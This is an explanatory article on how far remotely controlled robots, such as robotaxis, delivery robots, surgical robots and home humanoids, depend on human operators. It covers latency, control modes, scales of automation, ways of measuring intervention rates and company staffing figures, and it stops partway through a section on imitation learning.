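# How far remotely controlled robots depend on their operators, and what follows for oversight, emergency stops and accountability

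## What remote control of a robot involves

In remote control of a robot, also called teleoperation or telerobotics, a person directs a machine that he or she cannot reach. Distance is the usual reason, but *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), also counts danger and scale as barriers. For example, a bomb-disposal officer stays clear of the blast, and a surgeon works through an incision too small for a hand. The operator is the person who controls, advises or supervises the machine. The link is the wireless connection that carries sensor data to the operator and commands or advice back.

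Machines that look independent may still have an operator. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) observe that driving software cannot yet handle every situation a human driver can, and they treat remote staff as the way to run driverless services despite this. Calling a machine a robot does not show how much those staff do. The international standard quoted in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires only "a degree of autonomy", so the term covers machines that depend on their operators to very different extents.

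### From radioactive cells to other planets

The field began in the 1940s, when Raymond Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, started building manipulators for people who had to handle radioactive material from behind a shielded wall. Operators controlled the motors of his first machines with on–off switches and had no sense of touch. Niemeyer and colleagues describe these machines as slow and somewhat awkward. Goertz then connected pairs of arms with gears, linkages and cables, so that the far arm copied the near one and the operator's hand felt the forces at the other end. The length of the linkage limited how far away the operator could be. Electrical and hydraulic drives later replaced the linkage, and Sheridan writes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that adding closed-circuit television let the operator sit an arbitrary distance away.

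Distance brought delay. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, two engineers at MIT, set out the problem in IEEE Spectrum (1967). An operator who sees the result of each movement late tends to make a move, wait for the picture to catch up, and then make the next. Accuracy stays high, but the time a job takes grows roughly in proportion to the delay. For a manipulator on the Moon they gave an average round-trip delay of 2.6 seconds, which they thought might be tolerable. For Mars they gave a minimum of 188 seconds, and that would "certainly be excessive". (The Mars figure matches a radio signal's travel time one way at closest approach, so the true round trip is about twice as bad.)

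They saw two solutions. One was a robot that performs the task by itself and copes with nearly every contingency. The other, which they favoured and called supervisory control, puts a computer beside the manipulator to make the simple, routine decisions. The operator sets a sequence of subgoals, adjusts the machine now and then, and makes up for its limited judgement. A second computer, on the operator's side, models the remote machine so that the operator can see a prediction of what it will do without waiting for the signal.

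Early tests supported the idea of supervisory control. S. G. McCandlish, whose work Ferrell and Sheridan report, simulated a manipulator that moves a block from one hole to another, and offered practised operators automatic routines for parts of the task. They eventually needed fewer commands, but not at first, and they did worse than before on the part they still handled themselves because they used the help to make the task easier rather than to do it better. Hill and Bliss, at Stanford Research Institute, found an advantage for supervisory control both with a three-second delay and with none. Sheridan explains that it should help even without delay because a machine that is about to collide with something or drop what it holds may need to react faster than any distant person can.

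Direct control, the older method, remained in use wherever the link was good enough. In 2001 a surgeon in New York used it to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, relying on sight alone. ROTEX, a German robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, had a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, and its operators worked with predictive displays and the robot's own local sensing. ROKVISS, a later German robot on the International Space Station, had a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, short enough for the operator on the ground to feel the forces on the arm. The rovers on Mars, with delays of several minutes, work under supervisory control.

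### One loop, from camera to wheel

Suppose builders have put a fence in the way of a delivery robot, a wheeled box that carries groceries along a pavement, and an operator has to steer it around. The robot's cameras record the fence. An onboard computer compresses the video, which would otherwise overwhelm the link, and sends it by radio to the operator's workstation, which decodes and displays it. The operator sees the fence, decides to go left, and pushes a joystick. The workstation encodes and transmits that movement, software on the robot converts it into wheel speeds, and the motors turn the wheels. By then the cameras have recorded new pictures, and the process repeats.

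Every step takes time, and the resulting delay is called latency. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) timed both halves of the control loop over commercial mobile networks, using motion sensors on the steering wheels of a research car in a Luxembourg car park and a remote desk nearby. Over 5G, the whole loop took an average of 499 milliseconds, excluding the operator's thinking time.

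| Stage | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Camera | about 120 |
| Preparing the picture for sending | 39 |
| Network, car to operator | 15 |
| Processing the received picture | 10.5 |
| Monitor | 8 |
| Reading the operator's steering wheel | 5 |
| Processing the command, both ends | 20 |
| Network, operator to car | 10 |
| Car's steering mechanism | about 270 |

Provost and colleagues estimated the two largest figures by subtracting what they could measure from the total. Even so, the network accounts for only about a twentieth of the delay. Switching from 4G to 5G reduced the median delay from 516 to 498 milliseconds. These figures come from one prototype car with one camera, tested while stationary.

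Other robots show a similar pattern in the one-way delay between the operator's movement and the robot's. In *ExtremControl* (2026), which describes a fast humanoid robot, this delay is 54 or 64 milliseconds depending on the sensing equipment, and 46 of those milliseconds come from the robot's body catching up with its instructions. In *Phone2Act* (2026), an operator controls an industrial arm by moving a smartphone. The delay there averages 395 milliseconds, mostly because the arm is heavy and its maker smooths its movements for safety. *Teleopit* (2026), which describes another humanoid system, reports responses within about 50 to 150 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, though one of its four measured paths ends at a display rather than a moving hand.

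A company that quotes only its network delay, or only its software's running time, tells us little about the total delay. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) recommends timing from the command to the robot's motion. For video, *TeleMultiStream* (2026) points out that software timestamps miss both the time the camera takes to deliver a frame and the time between the headset's software finishing a picture and the display showing it. All of this delay affects the operator, who sees a late picture and so misjudges where the robot is, overshoots, waits and corrects backwards. How much delay people can tolerate has to be found by experiment.

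### Why a radio link is not a long cable

Goertz's linkages passed on every movement almost at once, and to nobody else. A radio link guarantees neither of these things.

Steady delay is perhaps the mildest of the link's faults, since an operator can learn to allow for it. Variable delay is harder to manage. In the Luxembourg tests, the middle half of the 5G delay measurements spanned 56 milliseconds, with the car parked and the operator in a nearby building. Provost and colleagues cite large-scale measurements in which variability, especially in moving vehicles, remained a key obstacle to remote driving. Messages also go missing. Niemeyer and colleagues warn that variable delay and lost data can easily destabilise a system that feeds forces back to the operator's hand. The operator reacts to a push that has already ended, and the reaction sets off another. When the gaps last so long that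 the machine and operator can no longer exchange usable messages, the link is lost and the machine has to act on its own.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, is also limited and shared by many users. Video uses the most. Provost and colleagues estimated their 15 milliseconds by dividing the size of an average compressed picture by the data rate they observed. The same calculation gives about 7 milliseconds for their smallest pictures and 36 for their largest. An engineer can reduce the delay by sending coarser pictures, but the operator then sees less detail.

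Buildings can also block the radio signal, and other transmitters can interfere with it by accident. Anyone within range can try to eavesdrop, send their own commands, or jam the channel with noise. Encryption and authentication (proof that a message comes from the real operator) help against eavesdropping and false commands, but not against jamming.

### Four ways to pass a blocked pavement

How much a bad link matters depends on what the operator does. Consider the fence again.

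Under direct remote control, the operator commands the robot's movements continuously over the link. For road vehicles, this is called remote driving. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ground robots, describes a "safeguarded" variant in which the robot checks each command against its own sensors and suppresses those that would lead to a collision or a fall. It also describes shared control, in which the operator gives a direction and the robot works out the detailed motion.

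Under remote supervision, the modern form of Ferrell and Sheridan's idea, the operator sets goals, watches the robot and can intervene, while the robot acts by itself between commands. The operator might tell the robot to reach number 14 by the other side of the street, then watch it find a crossing. Because the operator gives few commands, one person may look after several robots.

Remote assistance involves the operator even less. The robot stops at the fence and sends a picture with a request for help. The operator answers or suggests a course, and the robot's own software carries out every movement. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) lists four forms this help can take. In the fence example, they are roughly these: the operator corrects what the robot has perceived (that is a plastic sheet, not a wall), settles on a path together with the software, sets points for the robot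 to pass through, or gives it a complete trajectory, which comes close to driving.

Shi and colleagues offer the clearest test for separating remote assistance from remote driving, a distinction that has caused a good deal of confusion. They divide driving software into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a path, and acting on the steering, throttle and brakes. Operator input that enters at the sensing or planning stage is remote assistance, because the software still does the driving, while input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is remote driving. The test doesn't depend on the operator's equipment. An assistant might turn a steering wheel only to indicate that the vehicle should go round an object, and the software could use that as information without moving the vehicle.

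In independent operation, the robot has no operator. It detects the fence, looks for another route and, if there is none, returns to its depot or waits somewhere out of the way. It also handles its own failures, so a robot that can get round fences but needs a person when a wheel jams is not operating independently.

Some classifications add remote monitoring, which *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes as watching with very limited ability to intervene. Shi and colleagues do not treat it as a separate form, arguing that nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and what to do about it. That seems right. These categories describe what is happening at a given moment, so one robot may pass through all four on a single street.

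### When the distant party is a computer

A robot without an operator can still depend on its communications link. It may need software that runs elsewhere, such as a control model in a data centre, an arrangement called off-board computing. Suppose the delivery robot sends its picture of the fence to such a model, which returns a route. No person takes part, so the company can truthfully say that it employs no remote drivers, but the robot will still be stuck at the fence if the data centre fails or the link drops.

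Ferrell and Sheridan also had a computer at each end, but they put the one that controlled the manipulator beside it. Computing power at the far site was expensive, so they moved translation and display to the operator's side and kept the immediate feedback between sensing and motion at the manipulator. When a robot's control model runs in a data centre instead, every correction has to cross the link. This removes the delay of human reaction time, but the robot is still exposed to all the radio's faults. A back-up operator who relies on the same link can't reach the robot when that link fails.

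### Finishing the job and staying safe

Operator dependence is the extent to which a machine needs its operator to finish its job and to avoid hurting anyone. These two needs are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences if the operator suddenly stops responding. A delivery robot that has stopped beside a fence to wait for an answer will keep waiting, and the groceries will arrive late. If the operator was steering the robot along the edge of a road and it has no collision checks of its own, it may become dangerous within seconds.

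Remote assistance, like direct control, can need a person for safety and not only for convenience. The widely used definition from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, suggests convenience alone, since it describes help given "to facilitate trip continuation". Shi and colleagues show that whether someone must watch the vehicle depends on whether the assistant's answer keeps it inside its operational design domain, the set of conditions its driving software is designed to handle. Inside that domain, the software avoids collisions by itself and nobody has to watch. But if the software has detected an object and stopped, and the assistant marks the area as drivable, the vehicle may disregard that object, and its collision avoidance is no longer reliable there. In such cases, they hold, the assistant must monitor the vehicle continuously.

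An operator might tell a pavement robot to "cross at the next dropped kerb". This leaves the robot's own checks in force, provided it can handle crossings. If the operator says "that is only a plastic sheet, drive through it", the instruction overrides one of those checks, and if a child is standing behind the sheet, perhaps only the operator can prevent an injury. Both instructions are remote assistance, and the same person may give them within a minute.

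A robot under safeguarded direct control cannot move towards its destination without its operator, yet it may reject a command that would make it run somebody over. Feng and colleagues note that such interventions are local and cover only violations that the designers defined in advance. The operator therefore still carries part of the burden, though less than one would assume from the joystick.

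The same distinction applies to off-board computing. If the model in the data centre only plans routes, an outage means a missed delivery, but if it also detects pedestrians, an outage leaves a moving robot unable to detect them.

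## How dependence on an operator is measured

The oldest scale still in wide use dates from 1978. Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, listed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ in whether the person hears about it afterwards. At level 10 the person has no say.

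The scale measures who makes the final decision. A delivery robot that proposes a way round a fence and waits for approval is at level 5. If it announces the detour and allows ten seconds for an objection, it is at level 6. When the link drops, the level 5 robot stays where it is, while the level 6 robot sets off on a detour that nobody has seen. The scale does not measure how often such decisions come up or who steers afterwards.

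Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function gets its own level of automation, so the result is a profile rather than a single number. ALFUS, a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and "human independence". The last is roughly the inverse of operator dependence. The other two are needed to interpret it, since a robot may need no help only because its task is easy, such as crossing an empty car park.

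The usual scale for road vehicles is SAE J3016, which has levels from 0 to 5 based on who drives and who takes over when the software cannot continue. At level 3, a person, who may be remote, must be ready to take over. At level 4, the software reaches a minimal risk condition (a stable stopped state) by itself, within the conditions it is designed for. Level 5 removes the limit on conditions. J3016 defines remote driving and remote assistance separately from these levels. Assistance does not change the level, so a taxi that needs advice once a month and one that needs it at every other corner can both be level 4.

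The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, drew up a separate scale for ships as part of a review of its rules. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists the scale's four degrees. At degree one, seafarers on board run the ship with some automation. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship while seafarers on board stand ready to take over. At degree three, people elsewhere control it with nobody on board, and at degree four the ship is fully autonomous. The first three degrees differ mostly in where the people are, so a ship can move from degree one to degree three without any improvement in its software. That move replaces the crew with an operator on shore and makes the ship depend on a link that it did not need before.

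The agency has since gone further. According to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*, it adopted a safety code for such ships in May 2026, with effect from 1 July. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reports that the code covers all four degrees. But Kasimatis, in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, points out that it also applies to individual functions, because he expects autonomy to arrive one function at a time. (He writes for DNV, which assesses ships for a fee, and function-by-function approval means more assessments. The point seems right anyway.)

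China has also developed grading scales for humanoid robots. Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025) mentions two grading guidelines that a Shanghai innovation centre released with companies and institutions. The China Institute of Electronics then introduced five grades, L1 to L5. According to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025), these grades are based on four capabilities: perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, execution and performance, and collaboration and interaction. Independence from an operator is not one of them, and a robot might even earn credit under "collaboration" for being good at asking people for help. A buyer who knows only that a humanoid is graded L3 therefore cannot tell whether a person sometimes controls its hands remotely. A broader national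 framework followed in 2026, covering core technologies, complete systems, applications, safety and ethics, according to TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026).

### Independent in steering, dependent in judgement

A single level of dependence misleads when a robot needs its operator for some tasks but not others, because an average describes neither. Waymo (2026), the leading American robotaxi company, told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. While it waits, the car depends on the agent for permission to proceed, but not for steering or braking.

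The table below splits the work into five functions and shows who typically performs each one on three machines. Individual products differ.

| Function | Surgical robot under direct control | Home humanoid with remote help | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Surgeon, through the robot's camera | Software; operator looks when it is unsure | Software; operator may interpret an odd scene |
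| Decide | Surgeon | Software for familiar chores, operator for new ones | Software; operator may confirm or suggest a path |
| Move | Surgeon; software steadies and scales the motion | Software, or operator for difficult handling | Software, with rare low-speed exceptions |
| Recover | Surgeon and staff beside the patient | Operator or someone in the home | Software, then operator, then a field crew |
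| Stop | Surgeon, bedside staff or the robot's fault detection | Robot, operator or resident | Software |

The surgical robot needs a person in every row, yet it may be the least worrying of the three if it loses its operator, because trained people are standing next to it. The humanoid is the hardest to classify. It may load plates by itself in the morning and need an operator for a wine glass in the evening, so the entries in its column can change with the chore. Feng and colleagues similarly treat the control modes of ground robots as points on a continuum, because real systems blend these modes according to the terrain and the operator's workload.

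Where the table says "software", that software may run in a data centre, and the row then depends on the link as well.

### Three numbers and a question

Scales classify designs. To find out how much a particular machine leans on its operators, one has to measure it at work.

The intervention rate is how often an operator steps in, per hour, per mile or per task. The rate depends on the unit. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger. Its intervention rate per mile with a passenger would therefore be almost twice its rate per mile driven, if both counted the same interventions.

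The share of operating time with an operator engaged takes duration into account. It equals *r* × *d*, where *r* is the number of times the robot needs help per hour and *d* is the average length of a session in hours. A delivery robot that needs help twelve times an hour, for ten seconds each time, has an operator engaged for two minutes in every hour, or 3.3% of the time. A robot that needs help once an hour for two minutes has the same share. It helps to know both *r* and *d*, because the first robot stops often for minor problems, while the second has probably run into serious trouble.

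Another measure is the length of safe unattended operation, which is how long the machine can run with nobody available before it becomes dangerous. This can be much longer than the time before it gets stuck. The average is a poor guide because somebody can be hurt the one time the interval is short. A long period without a dangerous event is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*n*. So 300 hours without a dangerous event cannot rule out a rate of one every hundred hours at the usual 95% confidence. The hours also have to be unattended, because if an operator steps in during a test, nobody learns whether the machine would have coped.

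Finally, dependence can be assessed by what a robot does when no operator responds. This gives a description rather than a number, but it is the most direct way to tell a machine that needs its operator to finish the job from one that needs its operator to stay safe. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. Replying for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, a robotaxi company whose letter Markey's office published together with Interiano's, wrote that a car stays in its minimal risk condition if remote staff cannot resolve its problem, and that the company may send someone to it. Both replies are the companies' own descriptions of how their vehicles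 are designed to behave.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo, its cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm. Answers came late, and some cars stood at dark junctions until they got one. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars by hand. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, not a broken link. When answers came late, these cars stood still, which is far better than a collision but holds up traffic.

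### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

Most companies don't publish their staffing, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each agent helps one car at a time and all the cars are running, agents can be helping for at most 2.3% (70 ÷ 3,000) of the fleet's total running time.

This is an upper limit because agents on duty spend some of their time in a pool, waiting for the next request. The 70 also include an event response team, whose members deal with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. The true share could be 2% or 0.2%, and we can't work it out from the staffing figure.

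Assuming that every car is running, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Some cars are charging or in the workshop, so the same 70 people could attend a larger share of those on the road. A participant in an online discussion with xnx (2026) raised this objection and calculated from mileage instead. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 57,000 for each agent on duty. A car that averages 25 mph day and night covers roughly 4,000 miles a week. Each agent therefore corresponds to at least 14 running cars, which puts the ceiling on the share attended at about 7%.

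The 25 mph average is a guess, and the result depends on it. At 15 mph, perhaps more realistic in city traffic, the same mileage needs about 1,600 cars on the road at any moment, and the ceiling falls to 4.4%. All 3,000 cars would be running around the clock only if they averaged just 8 mph. So 2.3% is probably too low a ceiling, and 3 to 7% is safer.

Dividing agents' working time by the number of rides avoids having to guess how many cars are running. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives over 400,000 rides a week. That is at most 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, including any help the car needed on its way to the passenger. In its letter to Markey, Waymo gives the average time between a request and the advice as "a matter of seconds". If one session took 15 seconds, which is only an assumption, agents would have time for at most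 seven sessions per ride, though the actual number could be well below one.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the 70 agents as "overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis", which is about 43 cars per agent. Waymo denies that the agents oversee cars in this sense, since they answer requests and do not watch particular cars. The ratio doesn't show how many cars each agent looks after, or how many machines one person could look after.

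The February figures are also getting old. Hubbard puts Waymo's rides in California alone at about 357,000 a week in September 2026, not far below the total for all its cities in February. Dividing the September rides by the February number of agents would give a high but meaningless ratio, because the two figures are from different months.

### What counts as an intervention

Published rates are rare. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, said that remote staff assisted its robotaxis 2 to 4% of the time on average. General Motors has since ended that service. Vogt was describing the help that Cruise's cars received, whereas the calculation above gives the most help that Waymo's staff could have provided. The figures therefore don't show that Waymo's cars need as much help as Cruise's did.

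*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned declined to say how often their staff step in. Some of what they did release is easily mistaken for a rate. Motional's letter states that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These percentages show what the interactions were about, not how many there were. The total fell by almost nine tenths if the number of other interactions stayed constant, but it may not have fallen at all if that number rose sharply.

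Crash reports have the opposite defect, because they give the number of crashes but no total to divide it by. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relies on the news site Electrek, describes five collisions after a remote operator took control of a Tesla robotaxi, including one with a parked car at about 0.4 mph and one with a construction barrier at 9 mph. Tesla does not disclose how many takeovers there were, and five collisions would be alarming in fifty takeovers but might not be in fifty thousand.

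Before a company can publish its intervention rate, it has to decide what to count. Suppose a driverless taxi sends twenty requests for help in a day. In fourteen cases, the car resolves the question before anyone replies. An agent answers the other six. Three of those answers confirm what the car was going to do, two change its path, and one ends with a field worker driving it away. The company could report twenty interventions if it counts requests, six if it counts answers, three if it counts changed outcomes, or one if it counts retrievals.

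In its letter, Waymo argues against counting requests. Its cars ask for context even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. A raw count would therefore exaggerate how much the cars need people and penalise a company for making its software cautious. This objection is fair, but counting only the answers that change the car's plan, a proportion Markey also asked about, would understate how much the cars need people. At a dark traffic light, for example, the agent usually just confirms the plan. That answer wouldn't be counted, even though the car may not move until it receives it.

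California instead counts "stoppage events", which are stops of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo objects that nobody can be certain the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop, and that its 1,593 stops during the power cut may include cars that were stuck in traffic. That seems plausible given the chaos that evening. On an ordinary day, the count probably understates dependence more than it overstates it, because it excludes any request that an agent answers within two minutes, and Waymo's agents answer in seconds on average.

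Companies also differ in what their operators can do, so one session is not equivalent to another. Tesla's letter says its operators can "nudge" a car forward or backward over a short distance, unlock its doors and reboot its system. As a last resort, an operator may take direct control of a stationary or nearly stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February the company had never used it outside training. Waymo's agents also check whether passengers have left the cabin dirty. A log that counts a cleanliness check and a period of remote driving as one intervention each is of little use for judging safety.

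May Mobility, another of the seven, wrote that the companies' numbers are not comparable and could mislead because nobody has standardised these measures. That is currently true. Even the word "driver" is disputed. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, and under SAE's definitions an agent who only gives advice isn't one. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, counts remote assistants as drivers, so he maintains that all robotaxis have them. Depending on the definition, a company could report the same work as no remote driving or as perhaps thousands of sessions a week. Koopman thinks the important question is whether the car and its assistant together are safe enough.

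Percentages need the same care with other robots. A delivery robot might travel a kilometre to its customer and need an operator only for one ten-metre road crossing. By distance, it is 99% autonomous. If the rest of the trip takes about eleven minutes at walking pace and the operator spends a minute checking the road and guiding the robot across, it is 92% autonomous by time. By trips completed without help, it is 0% autonomous. A home humanoid whose operator takes over for the last twenty seconds of every ten-minute chore would be 97% autonomous by time but would never have finished a chore alone.

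## The case for keeping a person in direct control

If a home humanoid cannot finish a chore alone, a person can work its arms from a distance. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) argues that robot makers should build a business on this kind of remote control. He had yet to see a humanoid do a household chore from start to finish. Laundry alone means emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting away, in cluttered rooms that differ from house to house. Most adults can do this in a house they have never seen. Crowe therefore proposes a "remote maid", in which workers miles away supply the judgement for robots in homes, hotels and care facilities.

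Another argument for direct control is that it makes a robot easier to stop. A robot that moves only on command has no plan of its own, so the operator can stop it by ceasing to command it. With an independent robot, someone has to notice that its plan is wrong and then interrupt it. The strength of this argument depends on the robot's controller. A controller that holds the last commanded position brings the robot to rest when the operator lets go, but one that holds the last commanded speed keeps it moving.

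Direct control also makes it easier to trace responsibility for an accident. Tau Robotics, a start-up that cleans homes in San Francisco with humanoids, assigns one trained operator to each visit, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. If the robot breaks a vase, the company knows who was moving the arm, though it is less clear whether the law would blame that person. When software controls the robot independently, the cause may lie somewhere in thousands of hours of training data.

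### From the operator's hands to the machine's

The operator of a humanoid usually wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras. Hand controllers or sensors on the body measure the position of the operator's hands many times a second. Human and robot arms differ in length, so copying the operator's joint angles would put the robot's hand in the wrong place. Software instead works out where the hand should go and which joint angles will put it there. A trigger closes the gripper. Many systems also have a clutch, a button that stops the robot's arms from following the operator's while the operator returns to a comfortable position.

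Even so, the operator does not control everything. Mugglehead's *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in San Francisco* reports that software at Tau helps with balance and the motors. A robot that is tipping over has to correct its balance faster than an operator could over a remote link.

A remote driver sits in a car seat with a steering wheel and pedals, facing screens that show the road ahead and to the sides. Vay, a German company, has used this method to deliver rental cars in Las Vegas since January 2024. A remote driver brings the empty car to the customer, who gets in and drives it normally, and a remote driver takes over again at the end of the rental. Nobody is in the car while it is driven remotely, but other road users are still at risk. Tesla's collisions under remote control show that a distant driver can misjudge even a very slow manoeuvre.

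Surgeons have used direct control the longest of the three. The surgeon looks into a viewer that shows a magnified, three-dimensional picture from inside the patient, grips two handles and works the camera with foot pedals. Software scales the movements down, so that five centimetres at the handle might become one at the instrument, and filters out hand tremor. The console usually stands in the same room as the patient, and remote surgery replaces a few metres of cable with a long-distance link. In June 2025, twenty-four years after the operation between New York and Strasbourg, Vipul Patel in Orlando, Florida, removed the prostate of a cancer patient in Angola. One successful operation shows that a surgeon can work across an ocean, but it is very little evidence of how often complications would occur. The appeal of direct control is clearest in cases like this, where the patient needs the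 skill of a particular person who is somewhere else.

### Giving software a veto

A purely obedient machine will also obey a mistaken command, which is why engineers use the safeguarded and shared forms of direct control.

The simplest safeguard is a speed limit. Suppose a wheeled robot can slow down by *a* metres per second every second and is *d* metres from a wall. To stop in time, it must not go faster than √(2*ad*), ignoring the time its brakes take to respond. With *a* = 1, the limit is 1 metre per second at half a metre from the wall and 0.5 at 12.5 centimetres. Even if the operator holds the joystick fully forward, the robot will creep up to the wall and stop. This works only if the sensors detect the wall.

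A common method of shared control blends two commands into one, *u* = *αh* + (1 − *α*)*m*, where *u* is the command sent to the robot, *h* is the operator's command, *m* is the software's and *α* is the operator's share. This helps when the two roughly agree, as when the operator reaches for a cup and the software fine-tunes the grip. Blending can fail badly when they disagree. If the operator steers left around a post and the software steers right, averaging the two commands sends the robot straight into it. Blending also weakens the argument from responsibility, because neither the operator nor the software commanded the movement that hits the post.

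In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) divide control of a pipe-bolting robot between software and an operator. Maintenance crews at nuclear plants and particle accelerators would rather do this job from a distance. The software performs one step at a time, such as moving to the bolt or tightening it, and waits after each for the operator to confirm the result. If something is wrong, the operator takes over with a haptic stylus that transmits movements to the arm. Whoever is in command, the controller lets the arm give way when it meets resistance and limits the tightening force.

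Pagliara and colleagues tested the system with misaligned parts, a wrong estimate of the bolt's position and a broken power driver. In the last case, the arm can turn the bolt itself because it has one more axis of movement than the job requires. The results favour keeping the operator in the loop, but the researchers simulated the wrong estimate and did not build the vision system that would produce such errors. How often a real system would need the operator to step in is therefore unknown.

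People also make mistakes in routine tasks. The same paper cites an earlier experiment in which 67.6% of participants who tightened five bolts by hand with a calibrated wrench made a mistake, such as using the wrong order. Software is better at keeping track of the order of steps, but human judgement is most valuable when something unexpected happens.

Large scientific facilities have long used direct remote control. In 1998, operators used it to replace the divertor, the exhaust component, of the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in Britain. Pagliara and colleagues report that operators of such facilities now mostly automate selected steps and keep a person in charge of moving from one to the next. This is closer to remote supervision, so even the places with the best reasons for direct control have partly moved away from it.

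### Two humanoids in the home

NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid robot from 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month. In autumn 2026, Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reported that 1X was still taking pre-orders and that American deliveries were due to start that year. 1X promises "basic autonomy" at first. For complex tasks that NEO has not learned, the owner can book Scheduled Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee can "remotely supervise" the robot.

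The expert who "supervises" NEO has direct remote control of it. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article, explains that the expert wears a headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and controls its movements. The expert can connect only after the owner has scheduled the session and then admitted them by voice or phone. Rings of light at the robot's ears are a different colour while the expert is connected. Owners can also put on a headset and control NEO themselves from anywhere.

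It is not yet clear how much of the work the experts will do. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in 2025, a person controlled it for every task (Fortune, 2025). SMARTmania reports that NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment. It nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. Using a human operator thus solved the problem of judgement, but the robot was still slow and unsteady.

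Tau keeps its humanoid robots and sells cleaning as a service. When it opened the service to the public in late July 2026, at $30 an hour, it had eight robots and used most of them for development. By November the price was $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots or $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). For many tasks, such as making beds and folding laundry, an operator must perform the motions while sensors transmit them to the robot.

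The magazine's reporter booked a cleaning without at first identifying themselves. The robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Cornelia Weinzierl, a co-founder of Tau, blamed heat, which had shut down equipment on the operator's side. A robot under direct control can therefore fail because of heat at the operator's site. Tau waived the charge, and a second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Two visits to one customer are limited evidence, but they match Newsroom America's general description of the robots as thorough, slow and physically able to clean.

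### Recorded control as training data

Neither 1X nor Tau wants operators to do this work forever. They argue that direct control is worthwhile because it both gets a kitchen cleaned and produces examples the software can learn from.

Robots can learn from their operators through imitation learning. At each moment *t* during a session, a computer stores the robot's sensor data, *oₜ*, and the operator's command, *aₜ*. Engineers then train a control model *f*, which takes sensor data and returns a command, to match the operator's commands as closely as possible, for instance by minimising the sum of (*f*(*oₜ*) − *aₜ*)² over all the recordings. Direct control suits this method better than remote assistance does, because an instruction such as "go round the chair" doesn't specify what each joint should do.

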